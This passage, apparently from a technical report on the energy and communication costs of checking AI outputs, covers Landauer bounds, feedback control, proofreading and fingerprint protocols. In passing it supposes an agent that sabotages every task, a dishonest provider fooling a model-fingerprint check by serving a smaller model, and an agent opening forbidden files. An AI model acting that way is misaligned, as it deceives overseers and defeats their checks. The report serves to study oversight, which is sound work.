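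Reading the standard answer without error gives the checker at most 17,000 bits of mutual information. The minimum energy for reading and later erasing these bits is the same as for erasing them alone.

### How a reversible check fits in

The kTI figure and the reversible check seem to conflict because they involve different ways of clearing memory. A reversible check can read 17,000 bits and then clear its memory without expending energy.

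Sagawa and Ueda point out that erasure is the measurement run backwards, except that the memory no longer interacts with the system. A reversible check keeps that interaction because it undoes each copy by repeating the operation that made it. An ideal machine therefore recovers any work it used to make the copy. For example, with the t = 4/5 memory, a checker that recorded a 1 would recover the 1.386 kT.

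The minimum of kTI therefore applies only to the information that the memory still shares with the answer when the two separate permanently. This is up to 17,000 bits for an ordinary checker, which discards its copy of the answer, but at most one bit, the verdict, for a checker that reverses the copying before the separation.

In exchange, the checker loses all other information it obtained. It cannot later report to the generator's developer which sentence was wrong, or detect that a later answer repeats a suspicious phrase from an earlier one. Doing either requires keeping some of what it read, and those extra bits count towards I.

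Undoing the copy also requires the original to be intact. If someone changes 100 of the stored answer's 17,000 bits at random positions during the check, 100 of the checker's cells will fail to go blank when it repeats the copying operation. The pattern of leftover 1s has about 880 bits of entropy, which the checker must then erase or keep. This method therefore requires the generator, or whoever stores the answer, to leave the answer unchanged until the check is over.

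### Instruments that use much more

The inequalities describe the best possible memory. Some realistic instruments use more energy, and the reasons help show which of these instruments matter for reading an AI's output.

Granger and Kantz (2011), in *The thermodynamic cost of measurements*, modelled a device that measures a system as it jumps at random between two states. The device also has two states. When it touches the system, the matching state drops to a lower energy, and the device settles into that state with probability p. Separating the device from the system then returns its energy levels to their standard values. The total work for the cycle simplifies to

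W = kT(p − 1/2) ln(p/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9 the work is 0.88 kT, compared with 0.37 kT for the information gained. For p = 0.99 it is 2.25 kT, compared with 0.64 kT. The work grows slowly but without limit as the error rate approaches zero. At an error rate of one in a trillion, it is about 14 kT.

The extra work comes from the sudden change in the device's energy levels. A gradual change would waste less energy, but the system might jump again before the reading was complete. Granger and Kantz distinguish this kind of measurement from recording, which stores an already known outcome in a memory. Recording can be done slowly enough to waste as little energy as the designer likes.

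A more dramatic result comes from Guryanova, Friis and Huber (2018), in *Ideal Projective Measurements Have Infinite Resource Costs*. They considered a quantum system and a pointer, the part of the instrument that shows the result. An ideal measurement has to meet three conditions:

- The pointer shows each outcome with the right probability.
- The pointer's reading always matches the state in which the measurement leaves the system.
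- The measurement does not change the probabilities of the outcomes.

The second condition cannot be met with finite energy, time and complexity. A perfect match requires at least part of the pointer to start in a perfectly known state. This amounts to cooling that part to absolute zero, which the third law of thermodynamics rules out when all three resources are finite.

However, Guryanova and colleagues show that a measurement with any error rate above zero needs only finite energy. Suppose a two-state pointer's upper state lies 30 kT above its lower one. Without extra cooling, its chance of starting in the wrong state is about one in ten trillion, and correlating it with an evenly balanced two-state system takes about 15 kT on average. If the pointer started perfectly blank, a single flip controlled by the system would make an ideal measurement. A reversible checker uses the same operation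 to copy a bit.

The largest gap between the energy used to run a system and the energy used to read it comes from an experiment by Natalia Ares's group at Oxford. In *Entropic costs of the quantum-to-classical transition in a microscopic clock*, Wadhia, Meier and colleagues (2025) built a clock from two quantum dots, tiny regions of semiconductor that can each hold an extra charge, and cooled it to 0.18 kelvin. The clock ticked once each time a single charge entered the left dot, moved to the right dot and exited. A nearby sensor recorded each move because its electrical response depended on where the charge was.

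Running the clock produced about 60 k of entropy per tick. Reading it produced between 10⁹ k and 10¹¹ k, depending on the method. Reflecting a radio signal off the sensor produced less entropy than passing a steady current through it.

With no voltage across the dots, charges moved forwards and backwards equally often, and the clockwork itself produced no entropy. The researchers could still tell the time by recording every jump, because the sensor's dissipation produced an irreversible record. When they turned the sensor's signal down too far, they could no longer distinguish the charge's positions, and the clock stopped working.

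Wadhia and colleagues regard amplification and readout as the most fundamental source of dissipation in keeping time at this scale. But their figures come from two particular sensors and differ by up to a hundredfold between methods, which suggests that neither figure is close to a minimum.

### Reading a digital answer

The generator's hardware does most of the difficult measuring before a checker sees a language model's answer. It turns each token into bits in stable memory, and those bits stay the same while the checker reads them.

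This means the checker can in principle avoid the extra work that Granger and Kantz describe. It can copy slowly because it does not have to measure a fluctuating system before the system changes state. Under their distinction between measuring and recording, reading a stored file is much closer to recording.

Stored classical bits have definite values, so a checker can copy them without disturbing them. The quantum result matters here only because it limits how well the checker's memory can be blanked before copying. A blank cell will occasionally hold the wrong value, but a tiny error rate is acceptable and can be achieved with finite energy.

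The clock experiment applies more loosely to hardware. A real memory chip also wastes energy amplifying a small physical difference into a usable signal. But the generator's own computer does too every time it reads its memory, so this loss is not specific to checking. Even if reading each bit of the standard answer produced 10¹¹ k of entropy at room temperature, the total heat would be only about 7 microjoules.

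These results matter more when the checker has to observe the machine itself, for example by measuring a chip's power use to find out whether it is running the promised model, or by reading a quantum computer's output directly. Both require a physical sensor that follows a changing signal. Such sensors dissipate more than kTI, but the experiments do not show that this energy would be large enough to restrict oversight.

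### Acting on what the checker sees

An overseer often has to act on what a check reveals, such as by correcting an agent's course. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a limit, in bits, on how much a measurement can help with this. The limit concerns the entropy of the system being controlled.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system's current state. A closed-loop controller looks first and chooses its action accordingly. Their theorem is

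ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in the system's entropy with measurement, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without it, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C. Each bit of information gained by measurement therefore allows at most one more bit of entropy reduction than is possible without measurement.

Measuring the system reduces the controller's uncertainty by I(X;C) on average. The controller then takes an action determined by the reading. For any fixed reading, this is an open-loop action, so it can remove at most ΔH_open more uncertainty. Because each reading leaves a different distribution, this step requires ΔH_open to be the largest possible reduction over all starting distributions, as *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* specifies.

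For example, suppose an AI agent has left a machine's dial in one of eight equally likely positions, and the overseer can only turn the dial by a chosen number of places. The position has three bits of entropy. Turning the dial without checking it leaves all three. If a check reveals only whether the position is in the upper or lower half, at least two bits remain after the turn. The overseer needs all three bits to be sure of returning the dial to zero.

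If the machine has a reset button, the overseer needs no information. Pressing the button sets the dial to zero from any position, so ΔH_open is three bits. This erases the old position, which takes at least 3 kT ln 2 of energy if the dial is a symmetric memory. It also discards any useful adjustment the agent made.

Similarly, an overseer can shut down an agent or restore a backup without knowing what went wrong, and needs more information only to be more selective about what to stop or undo. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for detailed monitoring when a reset would be acceptable, and a stronger one when the overseer wants to keep most of the agent's work.

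#### Systems that keep changing

Touchette and Lloyd also apply their limit to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If uncertainty about the system's position at least doubles at every step, whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep the system within a fixed range. If it measures only every tenth step, the uncertainty grows at least a thousandfold between measurements, and each measurement must provide at least ten bits.

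The theorem covers one round of measurement and feedback. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points to similar results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback.

Information can also go out of date before the controller uses it. Sagawa and Ueda describe an experiment in which a particle 300 nanometres across moved in an electric field shaped like a spiral staircase. A camera recorded its position every 40 milliseconds. Whenever random motion carried the particle far enough up, the controller switched the field to stop it from falling back.

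The particle climbed when the field switched 1.1 milliseconds after the picture was taken. It gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the work the field put in. This excess was about 28% of what the camera's information could have provided. When the delay was well beyond about 10 milliseconds, the particle had moved before the field switched, and it drifted downwards. An overseer of a fast AI agent could likewise receive accurate reports too late to act on them.

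#### Entropy and harm

An agent's behaviour can have low entropy and still be harmful. An agent that sabotages every task in exactly the same way is very predictable, and an overseer could not reduce the entropy of its behaviour any further. Touchette and Lloyd say that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient.

The overseer can also choose which system to apply the theorem to. If an agent writes a 100-page report and the overseer only has to approve or block one payment, the relevant uncertainty may be a single bit. The theorem then requires only enough information about the payment, not a reading of the whole report, though finding that bit may still take a lot of computation.

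Even a large amount of control information takes very little energy. An overseer who took in and later erased a billion bits a second would need about 3 picowatts at the kTI minimum. Getting the right bits to the overseer in time is likely to be much harder than supplying that power.

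## The added cost of speed, reliability and stored records

The minimum energies described so far are for ideal devices, which work infinitely slowly, receive only the inputs they were designed for, and never lose a stored bit. A real checker has a deadline, receives inputs its designer did not expect, and may have to keep an audit record for years. Each of these conditions raises the minimum, by anything from half of kT ln 2 to several million times as much.

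### Erasing a bit in finite time

A bead moving through water meets a drag force proportional to its speed. Moving it the same distance in half the time doubles the force, and so doubles the heat from friction. For an erasure that lasts a time τ, the minimum heat takes the form

Q ≥ kT ln 2 + a/τ.

The constant a depends on the device. It is an energy multiplied by a time, so kT·s is a convenient unit. Bérut and colleagues' fit to their bead data implies that a is about 8 kT·s. An erasure would have to take infinitely long to reach kT ln 2.

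The smallest possible a for a given particle is γD², where γ is the particle's friction coefficient and D is the Wasserstein distance between the starting and final distributions of its position. This result comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began in 1781 with the question of how to move a pile of sand with the least effort. In one dimension, D is the root-mean-square distance the particle has to travel if the rearrangement preserves the order of positions, so that the leftmost starting position moves to the leftmost final position and so on. The erasure that takes the least work also moves each part of the distribution at a constant speed.

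Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, reached this minimum in the laboratory. They trapped a silica particle, half a micrometre wide, in water using a laser that swept back and forth 16,000 times a second. By varying the speed of the sweep, they could give the trap almost any shape and change it from moment to moment.

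The experimenters first tried a simpler task than erasure, shifting the particle's distribution by 300 nanometres and squeezing it to half its width. The optimal procedure matched the theoretical minimum work within the error bars. Moving and tightening the trap at a steady rate took more work because the particle lagged behind. A third procedure followed the ideal route but changed speed partway. Its extra work was also proportional to 1/τ but stayed above the minimum, so a 1/τ curve does not prove that a device uses as little work as possible.

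To perform the erasure, they gradually turned two wells into one, repeating this more than 5,000 times for each particle. The particle ended on the correct side 98.4% of the time, and the work again matched the minimum. The work fell when they deliberately left some of the distribution in the wrong well, because a less reliable erasure takes less work at any given speed.

Few devices can reshape their wells this freely. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, worked out the minimum for an operator who can only tilt the wells and raise or lower the barrier between them. For very fast erasure, the work approaches C/τ, with

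C = m₂q² / (μ(m₂ + q²)).

Here m₂ is the particle's mean squared distance from the midpoint at the start, and μ is its mobility, the inverse of friction. The value of q depends on the required success rate. If the erasure must succeed 99.9% of the time, q is the starting position with 0.1% of the distribution beyond it on the side farthest from the target.

In the worked example, with a 4 kT barrier and 99.9% success, the restricted operator needs 37% more work than one with full control. As the success rate approaches 100%, the restricted operator's work approaches twice that of the other. An operator with full control moves only what is in the wrong well, while tilting and squeezing also move what is already in the right one. Raising the success rate from 99.9% to near-certainty increases the restricted operator's minimum work by just under half, so reliability adds fairly little work here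 compared with speed.

These results concern particles in a fluid. Zhen, Egloff and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Bound on Energy Cost of Bit Reset in Finite Time*, derived a bound for any hardware that obeys detailed balance, which roughly means that at equilibrium every transition happens as often as its reverse. For a reset with error probability ε, the work above the infinitely slow value is at least

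kT(1 − 2ε)²/(ντ),

where ν is the average rate at which the bit relaxes towards equilibrium. A bit that relaxes at a rate of 10¹² per second could in principle reset in a nanosecond for an extra thousandth of kT. The penalty for speed is therefore unavoidable, but its size depends mostly on the hardware.

Feedback control may avoid the extra energy needed for speed. *Thermodynamics of Speed and Efficiency with Quantum Feedback* (Liu, Honma and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-level quantum system watched by a detector, with a controller that immediately reverses every jump in the wrong direction. With some kinds of surroundings, the system reaches a generalized Landauer bound in a finite time. However, the calculation excludes the energy the detector uses, and given Sagawa and Ueda's bound on measurement, this probably offsets part of the saving.

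### Serial and parallel machines

The penalty matters much more for a long computation, because all of its steps must fit within the deadline. *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (Konopik, Korten and colleagues, 2021) compared two ideal machines that each perform N irreversible operations in a total time 𝒯.

The serial machine does one operation after another, so each operation gets only 𝒯/N. Its minimum heat per operation is

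kT ln 2 + aN/𝒯.

The parallel machine has one processor for each operation, so each processor can spend the whole time 𝒯 on its operation. The minimum energy per operation is therefore kT ln 2 + a/𝒯, however large N is. With the deadline fixed, ten thousand times as much energy lets the parallel machine solve a problem ten thousand times larger. The same increase lets the serial machine solve a problem only a hundred times larger.

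Konopik and colleagues estimated the constant *a* at 2.5 kT·s from the measured energy use of an Intel Xeon Phi processor running at 1.09 gigahertz. With that value, to complete a million operations in one second, the serial machine must release 2.5 million kT per operation and the ideal parallel machine must release 3.2 kT.

Real problems rarely split perfectly. Konopik and colleagues also give formulas for a computation with a fraction that has to run in sequence, and for one in which each processor must do extra work to coordinate with the others. With the same a and the same deadline, they give:

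| Machine doing 10⁶ operations in one second | Minimum heat per operation (kT) |
|---|---|
| Fully serial | 2,500,000 |
| Parallel, with 10 extra operations per processor | 310 |
| Parallel except for 1% of the operations | 303 |
| Parallel except for 0.1% of the operations | 11 |
| Fully parallel | 3.2 |

Even 1% of serial work raises the minimum almost a hundredfold, but it remains thousands of times lower than that of the serial machine.

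The value of a is the weak point, because it rests on the assumption that all the energy the chip uses in computing is a penalty for speed. A real chip slowed to one operation a second would still leak current. The penalty could also be far smaller on other hardware. The lowest a that Konopik and colleagues found in any experiment was about 10⁻⁶ kT·s, for molecular magnets at around 1 kelvin. Planck's constant, which they suggest as the lowest possible value, is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ kT·s at room temperature. At that value, a serial machine could run at about a trillion operations a second before the penalty became noticeable.

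#### Checking in parallel what someone computed in sequence

Konopik and colleagues do not discuss checking, but one can infer from their result that a check that splits into independent pieces can take much less energy than the serial work it checks.

Suppose a generator performs a million steps in one second, each depending on the one before, and saves its state after every step. A checker with a million processors can use the saved states to test all the steps at once. If each test takes one operation, the minimum energy is 3.2 kT per step. The checker must also combine the million results into one verdict. Combining them in pairs adds 20 rounds within the same second. By the same kind of calculation, this raises the minimum to about 30 kT per step when the time is divided optimally among the rounds. The generator's minimum was 2.5 million kT per step, so the checker could test every step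 for about one 80,000th of the energy.

Language models are a partial example. A model writes its tokens one at a time because each depends on the earlier ones, while a model that reads a finished text can process all the positions together. The generator's arithmetic for each token is already highly parallel, so the checker's advantage comes only from not having to process the tokens in sequence. The checker needs the saved states, because without them it may have to repeat the sequence and incur the same penalty. Allowing the checker an hour instead of a second also reduces a/𝒯 by a factor of 3,600.

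#### Reversible checks at finite speed

Reversible steps also waste energy at finite speed, as on Thumann and Soloveichik's clocked machines, and Bennett's method doubles the number of steps.

If the deadline stays the same, each of the 2N steps must take half as long. This raises the total energy penalty from aN²/𝒯 to 4aN²/𝒯 but avoids N erasures at kT ln 2 each. If reversible and irreversible steps have the same a, the reversible check saves energy only when N/𝒯 is below kT ln 2/(3a). That limit is about one step every 11 seconds for a = 2.5 kT·s, and about 230,000 steps a second for a = 10⁻⁶ kT·s. A serial checker with a tight deadline therefore gains little from the near-zero minimum for a reversible check, unless its hardware has much less friction than present chips.

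### Mismatch cost

Even an infinitely slow device can waste energy if its inputs have the wrong statistics. For any physical device, some distribution q over its starting states makes it dissipate the least. If the actual distribution is p, the extra heat is

kT × [D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′)],

where p′ and q′ are what the two distributions become after the operation. D is relative entropy, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all states, which measures how far apart two distributions are. This extra heat is the mismatch cost.

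If a circuit that resets fair bits with the minimum possible heat instead receives bits that are 1 nine times in ten, D(p‖q) is 0.368. Every bit is 0 after the reset in both cases, so D(p′‖q′) is zero and the mismatch cost is 0.368 kT. Erasing such a bit already requires 0.325 kT, so the total is kT ln 2, the same as for any circuit that does not use the pattern in its inputs.

For a checker, the opposite mistake may be more relevant. Suppose an engineer optimises the reset of an alarm bit assuming the alarm goes off once in a million checks. If a faulty generator then triggers it every time, each reset releases kT ln(10⁶), or about 13.8 kT, of heat. Even an error this large adds only a moderate amount of heat, because the heat grows with the logarithm of the alarm's assumed improbability.

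In a program, the same hardware carries out every step, so q stays the same while the distribution of the program's states keeps changing. Even if q matches the distribution of the first input, there can still be a mismatch at the next step. Reversible steps are an exception, since they map states one to one and leave the relative entropy unchanged.

#### An error-correcting decoder

*Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (Abeywardena and Draper, 2026) calculates the mismatch cost of a complete program that repairs errors by decoding the [7,4] Hamming code. This code turns four data bits into a seven-bit word by adding three check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in a particular group of four bits even. If one bit of a group is missing, the other three determine it.

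In the study, the transmission line deletes some bits at random and marks the gaps. The decoder fills in what it can in each group and repeats this three times, because one repair may make another possible. Finding errors in unmarked positions would be harder.

The main program has 26 instructions, but its registers allow about 7.3 billion combinations of values. Abeywardena and Draper ran the program from all 531,441 combinations of data and found that it could reach about 4.2 million states. They then tracked the probability of each state for up to 300 steps, assuming that the hardware works best when all states are equally likely.

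At 300 K, the main program must waste about 0.2 attojoules (0.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules) per word. It also makes 30 calls to two subroutines, each wasting about 0.01 attojoules, which brings the decoder's total to 0.514 attojoules per word. That is about 180 times kT ln 2, or about 45 kT ln 2 per data bit.

Much of the loss came in bursts, when several states merged into one. This happened when the program overwrote a register with a value from memory and when it repaired words. Two copies of the same word with different bits missing become identical once the decoder fills the gaps, so the machine no longer holds a record of which bit was missing. The main program needed the least energy, 0.199 attojoules, when the line deleted half of the bits, because the inputs were then closest to the even distribution that suited the hardware. Under a different assumption about the hardware, the maximum rose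 from about 0.22 to 0.31 attojoules for the same computation.

The total excludes memory, which Abeywardena and Draper treat as an outside system, and any waste that would remain with perfectly matched inputs. Their method becomes impractical for larger codes because the number of states grows exponentially. A checker the size of a language model would have too many states to list, let alone match hardware to.

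### Proofreading in cells

Living cells use energy to check their own copying. When a cell copies DNA, the right building block binds to the template more strongly than a wrong one. At equilibrium, the ratio of wrong to right matches is e^(−Δ/kT), where Δ is the difference in binding free energy. According to *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application*, this difference alone would give one error in 10,000 to 100,000. The actual rate in organisms such as animals and plants is about one in a billion.

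In 1974 John Hopfield proposed an explanation, kinetic proofreading, and Jacques Ninio arrived at the same idea independently. It works like this:

1. A building block binds, and wrong ones tend to fall off sooner.
2. Those that stay pass through a step that uses up a fuel molecule and almost never runs backwards.
3. The building block has another chance to fall off before the cell makes the bond permanent.

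If the first chance leaves one wrong block for every 10,000 right ones, the second leaves one in 10,000 × 10,000, or one in 100 million. If the first leaves one in 100,000, the second leaves one in 10 billion. The observed rate lies between these two results, but this agreement depends on the starting error rate. *Reliable ligand discrimination in stochastic multistep kinetic proofreading* puts the error rate without proofreading at about one in 1,000, in which case reaching one in a billion would take three chances.

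The second test reduces errors only if the process uses fuel. Without fuel, building blocks could also enter the later stage by the reverse of the route out, skipping the first test. The ratio of wrong to right building blocks would then settle at its equilibrium value, however many stages there were. *Trade-offs and thermodynamics of energy-relay proofreading* describes the splitting of GTP, a common cellular fuel, as the usual irreversible step. Splitting one GTP molecule supplies a cell with roughly 20 kT of energy.

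Proofreading also discards some correct blocks. Suppose correct and wrong blocks arrive equally often, and a correct one passes each check half the time and a wrong one once in 200. One check gives an error rate of about 1%, and two give 0.01%. But the second check cuts the share of correct blocks that get through from a half to a quarter, and the cell uses about two fuel molecules for each block it keeps. Charles Bennett analysed this kind of trade-off between dissipation and copying error in 1979.

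The extra accuracy is often essential. *Many will enter, few will win* estimates that ribosomes, which build proteins, would have an error rate above 5% if they relied on binding strength alone. At 5%, only about one in five million chains of 300 amino acids would be free of errors. Squaring the error rate to 0.25% would raise that to nearly half.

It is debatable how strictly speed, accuracy and energy trade off against one another. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that the trade-off applies only at the limit of what a system can do, and that away from this limit, changing the energy barriers can improve one of the three without harming the others. The paper also finds that real proofreading systems have evolved close to the limit, where the trade-off does apply.

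The method also applies to AI checking, but a second test squares the error rate only if it is as likely as the first to catch a wrong item. That assumption is reasonable for a molecule, which holds on or falls off by chance. But a reviewer who accepts a misleading argument is likely to accept it again on a second reading, so repeating the same review may use twice the energy and catch few more errors.

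### Keeping an audit record

Simas's fallback argument was that keeping a record stable needs energy even if making it does not. In *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise*, Tanabe (2026) calculated the minimum energy this takes for one class of memory. Noise that cannot be switched off flips each cell at an average rate λ. A repair mechanism can flip cells back at up to ρ times the noise rate, but it has no outside copy to consult. The data can be spread over the cells with any error-correcting code.

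Over a time t, the heat per stored bit is at least

4 kT ln 2 × (1 + 1/ρ) × λt.

The minimum energy grows in proportion to the duration and the noise rate. With fast repair, it is about four times the Landauer bound for each flip that the noise would cause in a cell. Reaching this minimum requires spreading the data over very many cells. With two cells per stored bit and repair ten times as fast as the noise, the minimum rises to 7.5 times the Landauer bound per flip. It grows without limit as the density approaches 0.586 bits per cell, the most such a memory can hold reliably.

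Longer codes lower the risk of losing the record and use hardly any more energy per bit. Tanabe tested codes that store one bit for every two cells, over a period in which each cell flips about once on average. With 16 cells, decoding the memory at any one moment would give the right message 98.8% of the time, but the decoded message had only a 5.6% chance of staying the same throughout the period. That chance was 69% with 40 cells, and a 512-cell code exists with a probability of failure below 10⁻¹⁸. All the codes tested released heat at nearly the same rate per cell.

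Without an error-correcting code, every cell must be correct. To keep the chance of any error among the standard answer's 17,000 bits to one in a million at any given moment, the memory must release heat of at least 34 times kT ln 2 per bit for each expected flip. This minimum grows with the logarithm of the required reliability. Repair would also have to be about 17 billion times as fast as the noise.

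If noise flips each cell once a year, a copy of the standard answer stored with a good error-correcting code needs at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules over ten years. The four-petabyte record of every arithmetic operation behind an answer would need about 4 millijoules. Tanabe leaves out the energy needed to run the decoder, which could easily be larger. Abeywardena and Draper's small decoder wastes about 45 times kT ln 2 per data bit each time it runs.

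Tanabe's result gives Simas a positive minimum energy per record, but only for memories with noise that nothing can suppress. Many memories are passive, which means an energy barrier makes flips so rare that they need no repair. The bead that Bérut and colleagues trapped would stay behind its 8 kT barrier for about 3,000 seconds, and each extra kT multiplies the waiting time by about 2.7. A barrier of about 20 kT would therefore hold a bit for ten years on average, and one of about 43 kT would hold all 17,000 bits for ten years with a one-in-a-million chance of any loss. The memory does not release the barrier's energy as heat, because the barrier only has to be present. A regulator who wants long-lived records should therefore choose a passive medium where possible.

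Slower steps waste less energy, but a machine with noisy memory then has to maintain its data for longer. Tanabe combines the two effects for a sequential machine and finds a best duration for the computation. When the upkeep per second, in units of kT, is half the machine's maximum number of steps per second, the best duration is about 2.2 times the shortest possible one.

### The additions in order of size

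The units differ, since some of these additions apply to an operation and others to a word or a stored bit. With the examples used above, the order is:

| Addition | Example | Size (multiples of kT ln 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, serial machine | One of 10⁶ operations in a second, a = 2.5 kT·s | 3,600,000 |
| Mismatch, whole program | Decoding one seven-bit word | 180 |
| Upkeep of a record | One well-coded bit for ten years, one flip per cell per year | 40 |
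| Proofreading | One fuel molecule | About 30 |
| Speed, parallel machine | One of 10⁶ operations in a second, a = 2.5 kT·s | 3.6 |
| Mismatch, single reset | A nine-in-ten bit in a circuit for fair bits | 0.5 |

Upkeep could rank higher on the list, because it grows for as long as the record exists. In a memory with one flip per cell per second, upkeep would exceed the serial entry in about ten days.

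Of the penalties considered here, only the speed penalty for a serial machine increases per operation as more work is due by a fixed deadline. With this value of a, a hypothetical serial processor would release at least 10 gigajoules to complete a check of 10¹⁵ operations in one second. An ideal machine with a processor for every operation could do the same check with about 13 microjoules.

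## How many bits must pass between an AI and its checker

The estimate of 13 microjoules for the parallel check assumes that every processor already has the data it needs. In practice the data is often split between two parties. A company might hold an AI agent's logs while a regulator holds a confidential list of things the agent must not touch. Neither can reach a verdict alone, so some bits have to pass between them.

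Communication complexity is the minimum number of bits that parties holding different data must exchange to compute a joint answer. Andrew Yao defined the two-party version in 1979, and the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describe it as follows. Alice holds a string x, Bob holds a string y, and they want to compute a function f(x, y). They agree beforehand on a protocol, which determines who sends the next message. Each message can depend only on the sender's string and the messages so far. Each protocol is measured by the largest number of bits it uses on any input, and the communication complexity of f is the smallest such number among all protocols that compute f.

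Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power in this model, so its lower bounds hold for real computers of any speed. Its upper bounds are weaker, because a protocol that sends few bits might still require an impractical amount of computation.

### Are two files the same?

In the equality problem, Alice and Bob each hold a file of n bits and want to know whether the files are identical. Alice can simply send her whole file. If the protocol uses no randomness, they cannot do better:

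1. There are 2ⁿ possible files, so there are 2ⁿ cases in which Alice and Bob hold the same one.
2. A protocol that always uses fewer than n bits has fewer than 2ⁿ possible transcripts. For some pair of different files, u and v, the transcript must therefore be the same when both parties hold u as when both hold v.
3. Now give u to Alice and v to Bob. Alice sends exactly what she sent when both held u, and Bob sends exactly what he sent when both held v. The transcript is the same again, so they conclude that the files are equal, which is wrong.

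The third step works for any function. If two pairs of inputs produce the same transcript, swapping Bob's inputs between them produces it too. The inputs that share a transcript therefore form a "rectangle", meaning every pairing of a string from some set of Alice's with a string from some set of Bob's.

The result is very different if Alice and Bob can use randomness. Suppose they both see the same n coin tosses, one for each position in the file. Alice looks only at the positions where the coin landed heads and sends one bit, which records whether her file has an odd or even number of 1s there. Bob computes the same bit for his file and compares it with hers.

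Equal files always have matching parities. If the files differ, we can treat the coin for one of the differing positions as the last one tossed. Tails leaves both parities as they were, and heads flips exactly one of them. Exactly one of these results makes the parities differ, so Bob notices the difference with probability 1/2. With k independent sets of tosses, the chance of missing it is 2⁻ᵏ. An error probability of δ therefore takes about log₂(1/δ) bits, however long the files are.

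The proof for deterministic protocols does not apply to random fingerprints because it shows only that each fixed protocol has a bad pair of files. Each fixed set of coin tosses also has bad pairs, but any given pair is bad for only a small fraction of the possible tosses. This protection is lost if someone can see the tosses before choosing a file, since they could then construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

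If Alice tosses her coins in private, she also has to tell Bob which test she chose. *Quantum Computing* (2019) explains that, by Newman's theorem, this adds at most on the order of log n bits. Alice can treat the file as the coefficients of a polynomial over a finite field, pick a random point, and send Bob the point and the polynomial's value there. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so in a large field a random point almost always reveals a difference.

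### Comparing two copies of a large model

Suppose two sites each hold a model with 10¹² two-byte parameters and need to check whether the models are identical. Each file is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes.

| Method | Bits sent | Chance of missing a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Send the whole file | 1.6 × 10¹³ | None |
| Polynomial fingerprint, private randomness | 116 | Less than one in a million |
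| Parity fingerprint, shared randomness | 20 | Less than one in a million |

Sending the file over a ten-gigabit-per-second link takes about 27 minutes. The polynomial fingerprint consists of a 58-bit point and a 58-bit value.

The parity version is impractical in this form because it would need 20 shared random strings, each as long as the file. The 2015 lecture notes point out that a hash function published in advance can sometimes replace the shared coins. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. The deterministic theorem implies that some different files must have the same hash, so this method relies on the conjecture that nobody can find two such files.

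Each site still has to read its whole file. If a site skipped one parameter, a change to that parameter could not affect the fingerprint. At ten gigabytes a second, reading two terabytes takes more than three minutes, far longer than sending 116 bits.

If the fingerprints do not match, the sites can find a parameter that differs by repeatedly halving the part of the file that contains a difference and comparing fingerprints of one half. This takes 40 rounds for a trillion parameters. With shared randomness, each round requires a 30-bit fingerprint and a one-bit reply, for a total of about 1,240 bits, and the chance that any round gives a wrong result is below one in ten million.

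Fingerprints are less reliable for a checker than in Yao's model, because Alice and Bob cooperate fully and an AI provider might not. A dishonest provider could keep the correct file just to compute its fingerprint, while serving customers from a smaller model.

A fingerprint also cannot show how similar two files are, so a single changed bit looks the same as a completely different model. The sites can estimate the share of positions that differ, to within one percentage point, by comparing on the order of 10,000 random positions. Much finer estimates require far more communication. The lecture notes show that if Alice sends only one message, it must contain on the order of n bits to distinguish files that differ in about √n more than half of their n positions from files that differ in about √n fewer than half.

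### Certificates from an untrusted helper

Other questions cannot be answered with a short fingerprint. Suppose a company's log lists which of n files an AI agent opened, and a regulator's confidential list shows which files were off limits. Determining whether any file appears on both lists is the set disjointness problem. *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) notes that solving it requires the two parties to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to n, even if they use randomness.

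This is a worst case, in which both lists may be long. If only 100 out of a billion files are off limits, the regulator can send their numbers in 3,000 bits, provided the list does not have to stay secret.

A helper that has seen both lists, perhaps the AI itself, could supply a certificate. If the lists overlap, naming one shared file takes only log₂ n bits, but proving that they do not overlap takes many more.

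Klauck's *Rectangle Size Bounds and Threshold Covers in Communication Complexity* studies randomized protocols in which Alice and Bob both receive a certificate from an untrusted helper and exchange messages to check it. If the claim is true, some certificate must convince them with high probability, and if it is false, every certificate must have at most a small chance of convincing them. Klauck measures the communication as the length of the certificate plus the number of bits that Alice and Bob exchange.

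The certificate's bits have to count towards the total because otherwise every problem would take only a few bits. The helper could give Alice a copy of Bob's entire list. She could then confirm it with a fingerprint of a few bits and compute any answer herself.

Klauck proved that a certificate of disjointness cannot bring the cost below the order of √n bits. In outline, the proof goes like this:

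1. Suppose a protocol has cost c. There are then at most about 2ᶜ possible certificates.
2. Repeating the exchange between Alice and Bob on the order of c times makes the chance of error much smaller than 2⁻ᶜ. They now exchange on the order of c² bits.
3. At least one certificate must work for a 2⁻ᶜ share of the disjoint pairs. Fixing that certificate leaves an ordinary protocol with no helper.
4. A protocol of that length divides the inputs into at most about 2^(c²) rectangles, so one of them must be fairly large and contain almost nothing but disjoint pairs.
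5. Alexander Razborov had already shown that, for a suitable distribution of inputs, any such rectangle contains an exponentially small share, at most 2^(−βn) for some constant β. So c² must be at least proportional to n.

Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson published a protocol in 2008 that comes close to this limit. It uses on the order of √n log n bits. Alice and Bob each arrange their n bits in a grid with √n rows and √n columns. They turn each column into a polynomial that takes the column's values at the points 1, 2, 3 and so on. The helper multiplies each of Alice's polynomials by Bob's polynomial for the same column, adds the products, and sends the sum, a polynomial S.

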